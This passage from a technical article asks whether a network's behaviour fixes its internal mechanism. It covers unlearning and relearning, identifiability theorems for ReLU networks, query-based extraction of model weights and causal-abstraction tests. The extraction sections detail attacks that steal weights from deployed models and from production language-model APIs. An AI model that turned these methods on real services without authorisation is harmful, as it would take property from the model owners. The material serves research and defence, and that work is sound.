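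Output matching hid the first student's Korean without removing everything that supported it, and common unlearning methods have the same weakness. One of them trains a network to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted task. In the arithmetic experiment, ten steps of this training reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Further training soon restored the lost ability, but it did so much more slowly in a new network that had been trained from random weights to imitate the unlearned one.

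In a variation called UNDO, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned network's weights before training it to recover its outputs. They replaced the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. As α increased, the networks became more resistant to relearning, which is good evidence that the old weights preserved the ability. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a network trained without the unwanted data, for 60–80% of the computation. It worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, where it reduced scores on a general knowledge test by about five percentage points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having too little data and computation to repair the damage fully.

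Relearning speed shows that the students differ inside, but not that they compute their current outputs differently. What remains of the first student's Korean may lie in parts of the network that no longer affect its output, like the unused value in Geiger and colleagues' third algorithm. The students' outputs were also only nearly identical, and the small differences could reflect some remaining knowledge of Korean.

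### Where the differences come from

Architecture directly affects how a network can do modular addition. A network that adds the vectors for a and b before its first layer of neurons loses their separate coordinates, while one that places the vectors side by side keeps them. Initialization, the random choice of starting weights, also affects what a network learns, even when architecture and data are the same. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzed a simplified network in which each neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies. One frequency comes to dominate during training, and which one depends on the frequencies' initial strengths and how well their phases line up. Two runs can therefore produce networks that use different frequencies to reach the same answers.

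Lee and colleagues' two students had the same architecture and copied the same outputs, so the difference between them came from their starting weights, which were random for one student and the product of earlier training for the other. Language models usually differ in all these respects, which makes it hard to say why two of them disagree. The closest pair in Chlenski and colleagues' comparison was two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, which scored 0.96 for predictions and 0.83 for attributions.

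A surrogate trained only on a network's outputs has its own architecture and starting weights, and none of the network's earlier training. In this respect it resembles the student that began with random weights. If researchers had used that student to explain the student that began as the bilingual network, they would have found almost perfect agreement between the two, but no sign that the second could quickly relearn Korean.

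## When a function determines the network that computes it

Mathematicians have proved that some simpler networks cannot have hidden differences like the one between Lee and colleagues' students if their outputs match exactly on every possible input. The function then determines all of the network's weights, except for a few changes that don't affect the computation.

### Reading a small network off its graph

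Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4).

Its parameters are the weights and the added constants, called biases. Two kinds of change to the parameters never alter the function:

- *Permutation* reorders the neurons. Writing the term with x − 4 first gives the same sum.
- *Positive scaling* multiplies a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divides its output weights by the same number. For example, 0.2·ReLU(30x + 10) equals 2·ReLU(3x + 1), because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive.

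These are the trivial symmetries, which leave the same neurons active on the same inputs and change only the neurons' order and the scale of their activations. A network's parameters are *identifiable* if every other parameter setting that computes the same function in the same architecture differs from them only by trivial symmetries.

The parameters of f are identifiable from its graph, which is flat up to x = −1/3, rises with slope 6 until x = 4, and then rises with slope 11. Each bend marks the point where a neuron switches on or off, so its position fixes the ratio of that neuron's bias to its input weight. The change in slope, 6 at one bend and 5 at the other, fixes the size of the input weight times the output weight. Both neurons must be active to the right of their bends, because if either were active to the left, the graph would slope downwards before x = −1/3, where it is flat.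 Only the order and scale of the neurons remain undetermined.

### Three neurons that can all be reversed

The last step of this argument can fail. For any two numbers x and y,

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y).

Each side is a network with three hidden neurons. The table gives their activations, in the order of the formula, on two inputs.

| Input (x, y) | Left-hand network | Right-hand network | Output of both |
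|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| (1, −2) | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |

The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which holds because one of the two terms is always zero. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left, one neuron at a time, gives x + y + (−x − y) = 0. The networks therefore agree everywhere, but each neuron in one is active exactly where its counterpart in the other is inactive. On the input (1, 2), the left-hand network adds two activations to get 3, while the right-hand network gets 3 from a single neuron, so no reordering or positive scaling turns one into the other.

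Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that this identity is the only unusual source of redundancy in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The other sources are easy to spot: a neuron whose output weights are zero, a neuron whose input weights are zero, and two neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs and could be merged. Ramakrishnan also proved that the parameters with only trivial symmetries are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to any of these networks can remove all other redundancy. In the example, changing the weight on ReLU(x) from 1 to 1.01 is enough, because reversing all three neurons would then change the output by 0.01x.

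That repair offers limited reassurance, because the altered left-hand network and the original right-hand one differ by only 0.01·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.01 for inputs between −1 and 1. A researcher who measured outputs to one decimal place would be unlikely to tell them apart, even though every neuron in one is the reverse of its counterpart in the other.

### Theorems for deeper networks

The earliest results concern smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if a tanh network has one hidden layer and no smaller network computes the same function, its parameters are unique up to reordering the hidden neurons and flipping signs. A sign flip reverses a neuron's bias and all its input and output weights, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Charles Fefferman extended the result to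 deep tanh networks in 1994. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023), his theorem needs only a few conditions that typical parameters satisfy, and it shows that two networks with the same function must also have the same architecture, including the number of layers.

ReLU networks are harder to identify from their functions because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of its possible inputs. When all the neurons in a layer output zero, the network's output carries no information about the layers before it. Redundancies can also involve several layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that symmetries confined to single layers cannot account for every redundancy, and gives a complete set of symmetries.

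Most proofs for deep ReLU networks extend the reasoning about the graph of f. With two inputs, the graph is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along folds. A first-layer neuron produces a fold along a straight line. A second-layer neuron receives the outputs of the first layer, so its fold changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer fold that affects it. When two folds cross and only one bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. The pattern of folds can therefore reveal the neurons' arrangement as well as their weights. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this idea into a procedure for recovering weights.

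The theorems that followed cover different shapes of network:

- In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that each such architecture with at least two neurons in every input and hidden layer has parameters that are unique among *generic* ones, meaning those that avoid certain exact coincidences.
- Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave a condition under which two networks of the same architecture must have equivalent parameters if they agree on a given region of inputs. The networks then also agree everywhere outside the region.
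- Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They concluded that each has a set of parameters with no redundancy beyond the trivial symmetries, and that this set has positive volume.

The proof of the last result had a gap. It relied on two geometric conditions: the folds of every pair of neurons in neighboring layers must cross, and the function must change slope at every fold near those crossings. Ramakrishnan found a shifted version of the three-neuron example that satisfies both conditions and still has a non-trivial twin. A network with one hidden layer has no later layer from which to tell which side of a fold is active.

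Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, attribute part of the confusion to three meanings of "unique". A network's parameters may be unique among all parameters, among generic ones, or only among those that satisfy the geometric conditions used in the proof. Rolnick and Kording's argument establishes the last of these, which is the weakest, so it does not rule out that a network violating the conditions could compute the same function.

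### Identifiable parameters in almost every architecture

Grillo and Montúfar proved the strongest version for nearly all fully connected ReLU architectures. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a nonempty open set of parameters that are identifiable among all parameters of that architecture. Because the set is open, each of these parameter settings remains identifiable after any sufficiently small change to its weights and biases. Their result covers architectures that earlier theorems had left unresolved, such as a network with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 5 and 5 neurons.

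The proof builds a suitable network one layer at a time. The first layer's folds run almost parallel within a chosen region of inputs and never meet there. The next layer's folds cross all of them, and so on through the network. At least one neuron in each layer is active on every input in the region, so later layers cannot hide the folds of earlier ones. Grillo and Montúfar then show that any generic network with the same function must have the same folds in the same order of layers, and hence equivalent parameters. They rule out non-generic networks by counting dimensions. The functions that non-generic networks can compute fill fewer dimensions than those of the whole architecture, so some of the identifiable networks must compute functions that no non-generic network can.

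The restriction to generic parameters matters for mechanism, because without it the function may not even determine the order of the steps. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

f(x, y) = min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)).

The function's graph has three folds that meet at the point (1, 0). They construct three networks that compute it, each with two hidden layers and each producing a different fold in its first layer. On the input (3, 1), all three networks return −1, but their first-layer activations are (3, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 0). By contrast, they prove that there is an open set of parameters whose functions cannot be computed by any generic network with fewer layers, however wide it is.

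The theorem also determines the *functional dimension* of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's scale is arbitrary. Reordering neurons does not reduce the dimension because it is not a continuous change. With one output, the network with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 5 and 5 has 330 weights and 31 biases, for a total of 361 parameters. Subtracting its 30 hidden neurons gives a functional dimension of 331.

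Sussmann's theorem suggests a simple explanation for any remaining ambiguity, namely that the network has more neurons than it needs. Grillo and Montúfar show that this explanation fails for deep ReLU networks. Suppose that p and q are activations in the second-to-last hidden layer, which are never negative, and that two neurons in the last hidden layer compute

r = 2p + q + 1 and s = p + 2q + 1.

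Both sums are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If one output depends on r and another on s, a single neuron cannot supply both. But a neuron that computes r + s could replace the one that computes r, provided the first output then subtracts s. A neuron that computes r + 0.1s would also work, as would infinitely many other mixtures. Even after ignoring differences in scale, the possible mixtures form a two-dimensional family.

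Grillo and Montúfar again count dimensions to prove that such networks can have no spare neurons. The functions in their construction form a set with two dimensions fewer than the maximum for the architecture. Removing even one neuron lowers the maximum by at least three, so smaller networks can compute only a lower-dimensional subset of these functions. The result applies to architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. These architectures therefore have one open set of parameters that the function determines and another that it does not, even though every neuron in the second set's networks is necessary.

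### Most architectures or most weights

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that most ReLU architectures have some identifiable parameter settings. This does not imply that a typical network is identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question.

Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several small architectures, using the usual initialization for ReLU networks, and estimated how many had the maximum functional dimension. A network with a lower functional dimension almost always has a continuous family of other settings that compute the same function, beyond those that scaling produces.

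| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

These percentages probably overstate how many of the networks are identifiable, because the maximum functional dimension rules out continuous families but not isolated alternatives such as the reversed three-neuron network. The percentages may also not hold for networks in use, which are much wider than 15 neurons. The share rose when the input and hidden layers widened together, but fell slightly when the input width stayed at five and only the hidden layers grew. Grigsby and colleagues did not measure how training changes the share.

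A network can also fail to be identifiable for reasons that have little bearing on how it works. Grigsby and colleagues describe four:

- A neuron may never switch on, in which case small changes to its input weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighboring layers may never be active together, so the weight between them is irrelevant.
- A later layer may be off wherever some earlier parameters make a difference.
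- The activations that reach a neuron may all lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, so tilting the neuron's weights in certain directions leaves its output unchanged.

In all four cases, the ambiguous parameters do not affect any activation that the output depends on. Two networks that differed only in these ways would produce their outputs through the same intermediate values, so a surrogate could be mechanistically faithful to both. Reversed and mixed neurons, however, change the values that later steps use. The share of identifiable networks therefore does not measure how often behavior fails to determine the mechanism.

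### What the theorems leave out

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines identifiability relative to a family of parameters and a set of inputs. The theorems for ReLU networks compare fully connected networks, usually of the same architecture, and a surrogate seldom belongs to that family. For example, the network described earlier returns the larger of two positive numbers by halving the sum of three activations. The rule "if x₁ > x₂, return x₁; otherwise return x₂" gives the same outputs without adding the numbers or measuring the distance between them. A smaller ReLU network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), also gives the same outputs on positive inputs. Uniqueness within one architecture would not make either surrogate faithful.

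The theorems also assume that the function's values are known on a continuous region, which Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) note is never the case in practice. Their paper, *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, gives conditions, which a computer can check, under which a finite list of inputs determines the parameters *locally*, meaning that it rules out other settings close to the true one. Functional dimension gives a rough minimum for the length of the list. Each input to a network with one output supplies one number, so 330 inputs would normally be too few to determine the 361-parameter network even locally. Similarly, the 16 strings of four bits do not determine the weights of the networks for P and Q, which agree on all of them.

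Approximate agreement between two networks reveals even less about their parameters than exact agreement does. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2023) use the term *inverse stability* for the property that networks computing close functions also have close parameters, after allowing for trivial symmetries. This property does not hold in general. They cite a proof that for any architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer, and any activation function used in practice, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero even though any parameters that produce those outputs must grow without limit. Networks far along this sequence have nearly the same outputs as a network with all its parameters at zero, but very different parameters. So even when an identifiability theorem shows that exact agreement determines the parameters up to symmetry, a fidelity score of 99.9%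 does not show that the parameters are close.

A surrogate that met every condition would have the same parameters as the network, up to order and scale. It would be perfectly faithful, but only because it was a copy, and it would be no easier to read than the original. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a network's layers is more meaningful when its parameters are unique. Uniqueness answers the objection that an interpretation might describe only one of many equivalent settings of the weights, but it does not supply the interpretation. Someone who knew every weight in the network that computes P would still have to notice that its first two neurons together register whether a = b, and would need a way to check that the rest of the network uses them for that purpose.

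## Recovering a network's weights from queries

The identifiability theorems assume that someone knows a function's value on a whole region of inputs. In practice, a researcher can only query a network a limited number of times, each time choosing an input and recording the output. For small ReLU networks, these queries are enough to calculate the weights almost exactly.

Two papers established the approach. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) used the geometry of folds to recover a network's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) made recovery far more precise and treated it as a code-breaking problem, with the weights as the secret key. Both methods look for inputs where a single neuron switches on or off, use them to work out the first layer's weights, then move on to the next layer.

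### A worked example

Suppose that the hidden network is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and that the researcher knows only that it has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output.

The search begins by finding critical points, the inputs at which a neuron's weighted sum (including its bias) is zero. The researcher moves along a line and measures the slope of the output. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the output bends somewhere between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates the bend. With x₂ held at 0, the slope is 0 until x₁ = 0, then −1 until x₁ = 0.5, and 5 after that, so this line contains two critical points, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0).

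At each critical point x, the researcher then measures second differences. For a direction Δ and a small step ε, the second difference is

D(Δ) = [f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε.

Everything in the network that behaves linearly near x cancels out. Only the neuron that switches at x is left, and D(Δ) equals its output weight times |a·Δ|, where a is the vector of its input weights. At (0.5, 0), where f is −0.5, a step of ε = 0.1 gives these values:

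| Direction Δ | f(x + εΔ) | f(x − εΔ) | D(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ = (1, 0) | 0 | −0.4 | 6 |
| e₂ = (0, 1) | −0.6 | −0.1 | 3 |
| e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.3 | 3 |

The first two rows show that one input weight is twice the size of the other. The third value is 3, but it would be 6 + 3 = 9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite and the ratio is 2 to −1. The weighted sum must be zero at (0.5, 0), so the bias is −1 on the same scale. At (0, 0), the three second differences are −1, −1 and −2, so the other neuron has two equal weights and a bias of zero.

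These measurements fit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and its reverse, ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), equally well. The researcher determines the sign by moving away from (0.5, 0) while keeping x₁ + x₂ constant, so that only one neuron's weighted sum changes. The output rises to 0.4 at (0.6, −0.1) but stays at −0.5 at (0.4, 0.1). The neuron is therefore off at (0.4, 0.1), where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is negative, so the first version is correct. The same kind of test at (0, 0) confirms ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

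The researcher can now calculate both hidden activations for any input, so only the output weights remain unknown. Three of the earlier queries determine them. At (0, 0) both activations and the output are 0, so the output has no added constant. At (0.5, 0) the activations are 0 and 0.5 and the output is −0.5, so the second output weight is −1. At (0.6, −0.1) the activations are 0.3 and 0.5 and the output is 0.4, so the first output weight is 3. Any other choice of scale for the first neuron would have given an equivalent network.

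### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, the researcher removes each layer after recovering it and treats the next as the new first layer. But a line through the inputs crosses critical points from every layer, so the researcher has to tell them apart. Rolnick and Körding check whether a fold continues in a straight line far from where they found it, which normally only first-layer folds do. Carlini and colleagues do the first-layer calculation at every critical point and compare the results. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper layers give results that do not match.

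Beyond the first layer, the researcher cannot vary one hidden activation at a time. Carlini and colleagues instead move the input in many random directions and solve a system of equations for the weights. On average, half of the previous layer's neurons are off at any given input, so each critical point reveals only some of a neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore combine partial solutions that agree where they overlap.

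The sign test is harder still, since it needs inputs that change one hidden neuron and hold the others fixed. Such inputs may not exist if a layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions. In that case, Carlini and colleagues tried combinations of signs, and each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

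Rounding errors also build up. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine the recovered layers, roughly doubling the number of correct digits, before moving to the next one.

To measure success, they call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. With δ = 0, the bound holds for every input in the set. Their largest target was a network with 100,480 parameters trained to recognize handwritten digits. They copied it using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. The copy's output differs from the original's by at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ on any permitted image, and no weight is off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, after allowing for symmetries. The bound on the outputs comes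 from comparing the two sets of weights, so, unlike a fidelity score, it covers inputs that nobody tested.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Rolnick and Körding's procedure needed about 4 million queries for a network with 210 parameters, compared with about 65,000 for their own. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They missed some second-layer weights because the folds of the two connected neurons never crossed. This happens when the two neurons are never active together and the weight between them is irrelevant.

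Carlini and colleagues assumed that the researcher knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and sees the outputs to 64-bit precision. Later research has tried to relax these conditions.

### Recovery from labels alone

Many deployed classifiers return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", so a researcher cannot calculate second differences. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) instead uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the network's label changes. This method appeared to take polynomial time, whereas the first attack on label-only networks, from the same year, took exponential time.

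The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, with bends where a neuron switches on or off. In a network with three inputs, the points where a neuron switches locally form a plane, which meets the decision boundary in a line. Many planes contain that line, but a second, different line in the same plane is enough to determine the plane. The plane then gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that two distinct intersections are enough for first-layer neurons when the network has at least three inputs.

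The method needs to find each neuron's critical points, the places where it switches on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) showed that this is not always feasible. Some neurons in the paper's trained networks were on for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. If a neuron never switches off, no number of queries will find its critical points. A neuron that is always off can be left out of the copy, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and missing even one can stop the recovery.

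They work out what such a neuron contributes from the folds of the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays active, but Ito and colleagues note that it need not be identical to the original. Other neurons can supply part of an always-active neuron's contribution without changing any output, as in Grillo and Montúfar's example of r and s.

The other obstacle was recovering each neuron's sign, which determines the side of its bend on which it is active. The 2024 method starts at a bend, follows the decision boundary in both directions, and guesses that the neuron is active on the side where a later neuron switches sooner. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that individual guesses were right only 52% to 57% of the time on a network with eight hidden layers trained on small color images. Two papers from September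 2026 instead compare the boundary's direction on either side of the bend. On the active side, the direction depends partly on the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up with them more strongly.

Tang and colleagues combined this comparison with an exact algebraic method and recovered all 512 signs in that network, as well as all 320 in a network trained on handwritten digits. Recovering the digit network's signs took about 440 million queries. These experiments tested only the sign step. The researchers supplied the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and for the larger network they also calculated the boundary's directions from the true parameters.

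Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole procedure using only labels. They targeted trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made an earlier step of the procedure, grouping intersections by neuron, several orders of magnitude faster and extended the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images.

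### Recovery without a known architecture

Shen, Chen and colleagues (September 2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed a different condition, that the number and width of the hidden layers are known. Their method uses the network's numerical outputs. It tries one neuron for a layer, then two, and so on, and runs part of the recovery for each guess. If the guess is too high, the extra candidates are not neurons of that layer. The next layer's recovered weights on those candidates are zero, and the number of zeros equals the number of surplus neurons.

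Shen and colleagues recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested. The largest network in their main results has 55,050 parameters, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and 10 outputs. The faster of their two methods copied it in 44 minutes using about 8 million queries, and the copy's outputs were accurate to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. For three smaller networks, they gave the slower method the correct signs. These results suggest that the outputs of a fully connected ReLU network can reveal its architecture as well as its weights.

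### Transformers

Language models pose further problems because their inputs are words or word fragments, which a researcher cannot change by a tiny amount, and because attention is not piecewise linear. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by starting with the last layer, which turns an internal vector of h numbers into one logit for each token in a much larger vocabulary. The resulting lists of logits vary in only h independent ways. After h suitable prompts, every further list is a linear combination of earlier ones, which reveals h. The same lists also give the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear change of coordinates in the internal vector.

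"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. The internal vectors of these models have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. On the open model GPT-2 Small, the attack gave a vector length of 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The attack reveals nothing about the weights of earlier layers. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make it harder.

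An attention step has one or more heads. Each head computes a score and a value for every token in a sequence, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. A later theoretical paper, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026), showed how to recover a single head that returns one number. In a one-token sequence, the token's attention weight must be 1, so the output depends only on its value, not its score. With two tokens, the attention weights depend only on the difference between the scores, which a simple formula recovers from the output. For vectors of length d, this takes d + d² queries, or 65,792 when d = 256.

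Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that, with several heads, different parameters can give exactly the same outputs. For example, if two heads always score tokens identically, queries can recover only the sum of their contributions. Recovering the parameters therefore requires the heads to differ.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (December 2026) recovered a complete block, including attention, a feedforward network, and the normalization steps and additions that connect them. The main difficulty is that the feedforward network changes the output of attention before it can be observed. The researchers began with sequences that end in a token of zeros. Every head then gives all tokens equal weight, so the output depends on the heads' combined effect and not on their scores. Once they knew this effect, they could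 control the input to the feedforward network and recover its weights. They then submitted pairs of sequences in which one is the negative of the other. Negating every token leaves the scores unchanged but negates the output of attention, and from the two responses they could calculate that output. They used it to separate the heads, then adjusted all the weights together to fit the recorded outputs.

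Their largest block has 1,049,088 parameters and eight heads. At this scale, recovery took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, which is possible because each response contains 256 numbers. The accuracy depended on the number format in which the block ran:

| Number format | Largest relative error on new inputs |
|---|---|
| FP64 (64-bit) | 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 5.49 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.00107 |
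| BF16 (16-bit, with fewer significant digits) | 0.00816 |

Zheng and colleagues recover what they call effective parameters. An attention head computes its scores with a query matrix and a key matrix, but only their product affects the result. If each matrix were a single number, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 would give the same scores as weights of 3 and 4. The matrices that read a token's content and write the head's output also appear only as a product, and the normalization weights merge into the adjacent weights. Outputs can determine these products but not the separate factors, so a claim about what one coordinate of a query vector stands for needs evidence from the actual weights.

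The experiment used a single synthetic block. The researchers could submit any vectors within a size limit and see the block's output directly, while users of a commercial model submit text and see the result of many blocks in sequence. Zheng and colleagues report that in November 2026 another group recovered small synthetic transformers with several layers, but that method needed the final internal vector at every position and extremely precise arithmetic.

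### Why imitation usually misses the weights

These methods depend on specially designed queries, whereas researchers train most surrogates to imitate a network's outputs on ordinary inputs. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitation can also recover the weights. In one experiment, they trained 20 student networks on the outputs of a teacher network with four inputs and four hidden neurons. The students were the same size as the teacher, but none matched it exactly. Training stopped at weights where no small change would reduce the error, even though a perfect solution existed.

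Wider students avoided most of these dead ends. If a wide student matches its teacher exactly, it must contain at least one copy of every teacher neuron, apart from changes of sign or scale. Its additional neurons must duplicate others or cancel out. In the worked example, a student could split 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) into two copies with output weights 1 and 2, and add 5·ReLU(x₁ − 4) and −5·ReLU(x₁ − 4), which sum to zero. This student would have the right outputs, but two of its neurons would switch on at x₁ = 4, a value with no special role in the teacher.

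Martinelli and colleagues remove the additional neurons by training several wide students and grouping neurons with similar input weights, since only the teacher's neurons recur in every student. With students four times as wide as the teacher, this method identified 118 of 150 artificial teachers, 111 of them with the exact number of neurons. It also worked on image classifiers with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons. The recovered networks usually had less than 20% too many neurons, although one ReLU network was recovered at nearly twice its true size. For ReLU and similar activation functions, the method does not determine the neurons' signs and adds a linear term to correct the outputs, so a recovered neuron may be on when the original is off.

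The method works with many activation functions and does not need specially designed inputs. Its main limit is the computation needed to train students until they match the teacher almost perfectly, which is hard for larger networks. Typical distillation doesn't attempt such a close match, because its students only need to perform well.

A model trained to imitate a network can agree closely with it without having recovered its weights. Biswas and colleagues combined partial recovery with training on labels, in experiments that gave the procedure some inside information about the target network. When they withheld the true weights from the step that determines signs, the signs were less accurate, but the finished models still agreed closely with the target's labels.

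### What a recovered network is good for

If recovery succeeds, the copy has the same neurons as the original, apart from their order and scale. A researcher can then read the original's activations from the copy, and intervening on one of the copy's neurons has the same effect as the matching intervention on the original. Outsiders could study the mechanism of a closed network this way, but researchers have fully recovered only networks that are tiny compared with commercial language models.

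The copy still has to be interpreted. For Zheng and colleagues' block, it is a list of about a million numbers, with no indication of what any head or neuron contributes to a task.

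## Testing a surrogate by swapping internal states

The main way to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm is to change an internal state of the network, make the matching change in the algorithm, and see whether the two still give the same output.

### One swap that separates P and Q

In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs a model on a *source* input and records an internal value. The researcher then runs the model on another input, the *base*, and replaces the value at the same place with the recorded one.

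Algorithm P compares a with b and c with d, while algorithm Q compares a with c and b with d. Each returns 1 if its two comparisons give the same answer. The table shows a swap with base 0 0 0 0 and source 1 0 1 0.

| Run | P: (a = b), (c = d) | Output of P | Q: (a = c), (b = d) | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Base, with the first value from the source | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

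The swap changes P's output to 0 but leaves Q's at 1, so a single intervention distinguishes two algorithms that give the same output on every input. Each of Q's variables has the same value on the source as on the base, so no swap between these two inputs can change Q's output, whichever variable we pair with P's (a = b).

The same thing happens in the ReLU networks for P and Q. On the source input, the first-layer neurons of the P network take the values 1, 0, 1 and 0. On the base input, all four are 0. Copying the first pair of values from the source to the base gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the network's output rises from 0 to 0.01, which counts as the answer 0. In the Q network, all four neurons are 0 on both inputs, so the answer stays at 1.

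### Causal abstraction

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires an *alignment map* from the network's internal states to the values of the algorithm's variables. For the P network, Geiger and colleagues map the first pair of neurons to (a = b), which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if they differ. They map the second pair to (c = d) in the same way and ignore the second layer. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any map of this kind combines three simplifications: ignoring some neurons, grouping others into one variable, and merging some of their values. Here, for example, the map merges the first pair's activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value 0.

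Let N be the network, A the algorithm and τ the alignment map. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm. A is a *causal abstraction* of N if

τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(A with ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a match. "Run" stands for all the values a model takes, including its output. The formula says that two routes through a diagram lead to the same place, which mathematicians express by saying that the diagram commutes:

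```
intervention i     -- run the network -->    network's values
      |                                            |
      | ω                                          | τ
      v                                            v
intervention ω(i)  -- run the algorithm -->  algorithm's values
```

In the example, i sets the first pair of neurons to (1, 0) while the network runs on 0 0 0 0. Translating the result gives (a = b) = 0, (c = d) = 1 and an output of 0. Running P on the same input with (a = b) set to 0 gives the same three values.

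Q cannot be matched to the first layer of the P network. All four neurons are 0 on both 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 1 1, but Q's variable (a = c) is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so no function of the four activations can compute it.

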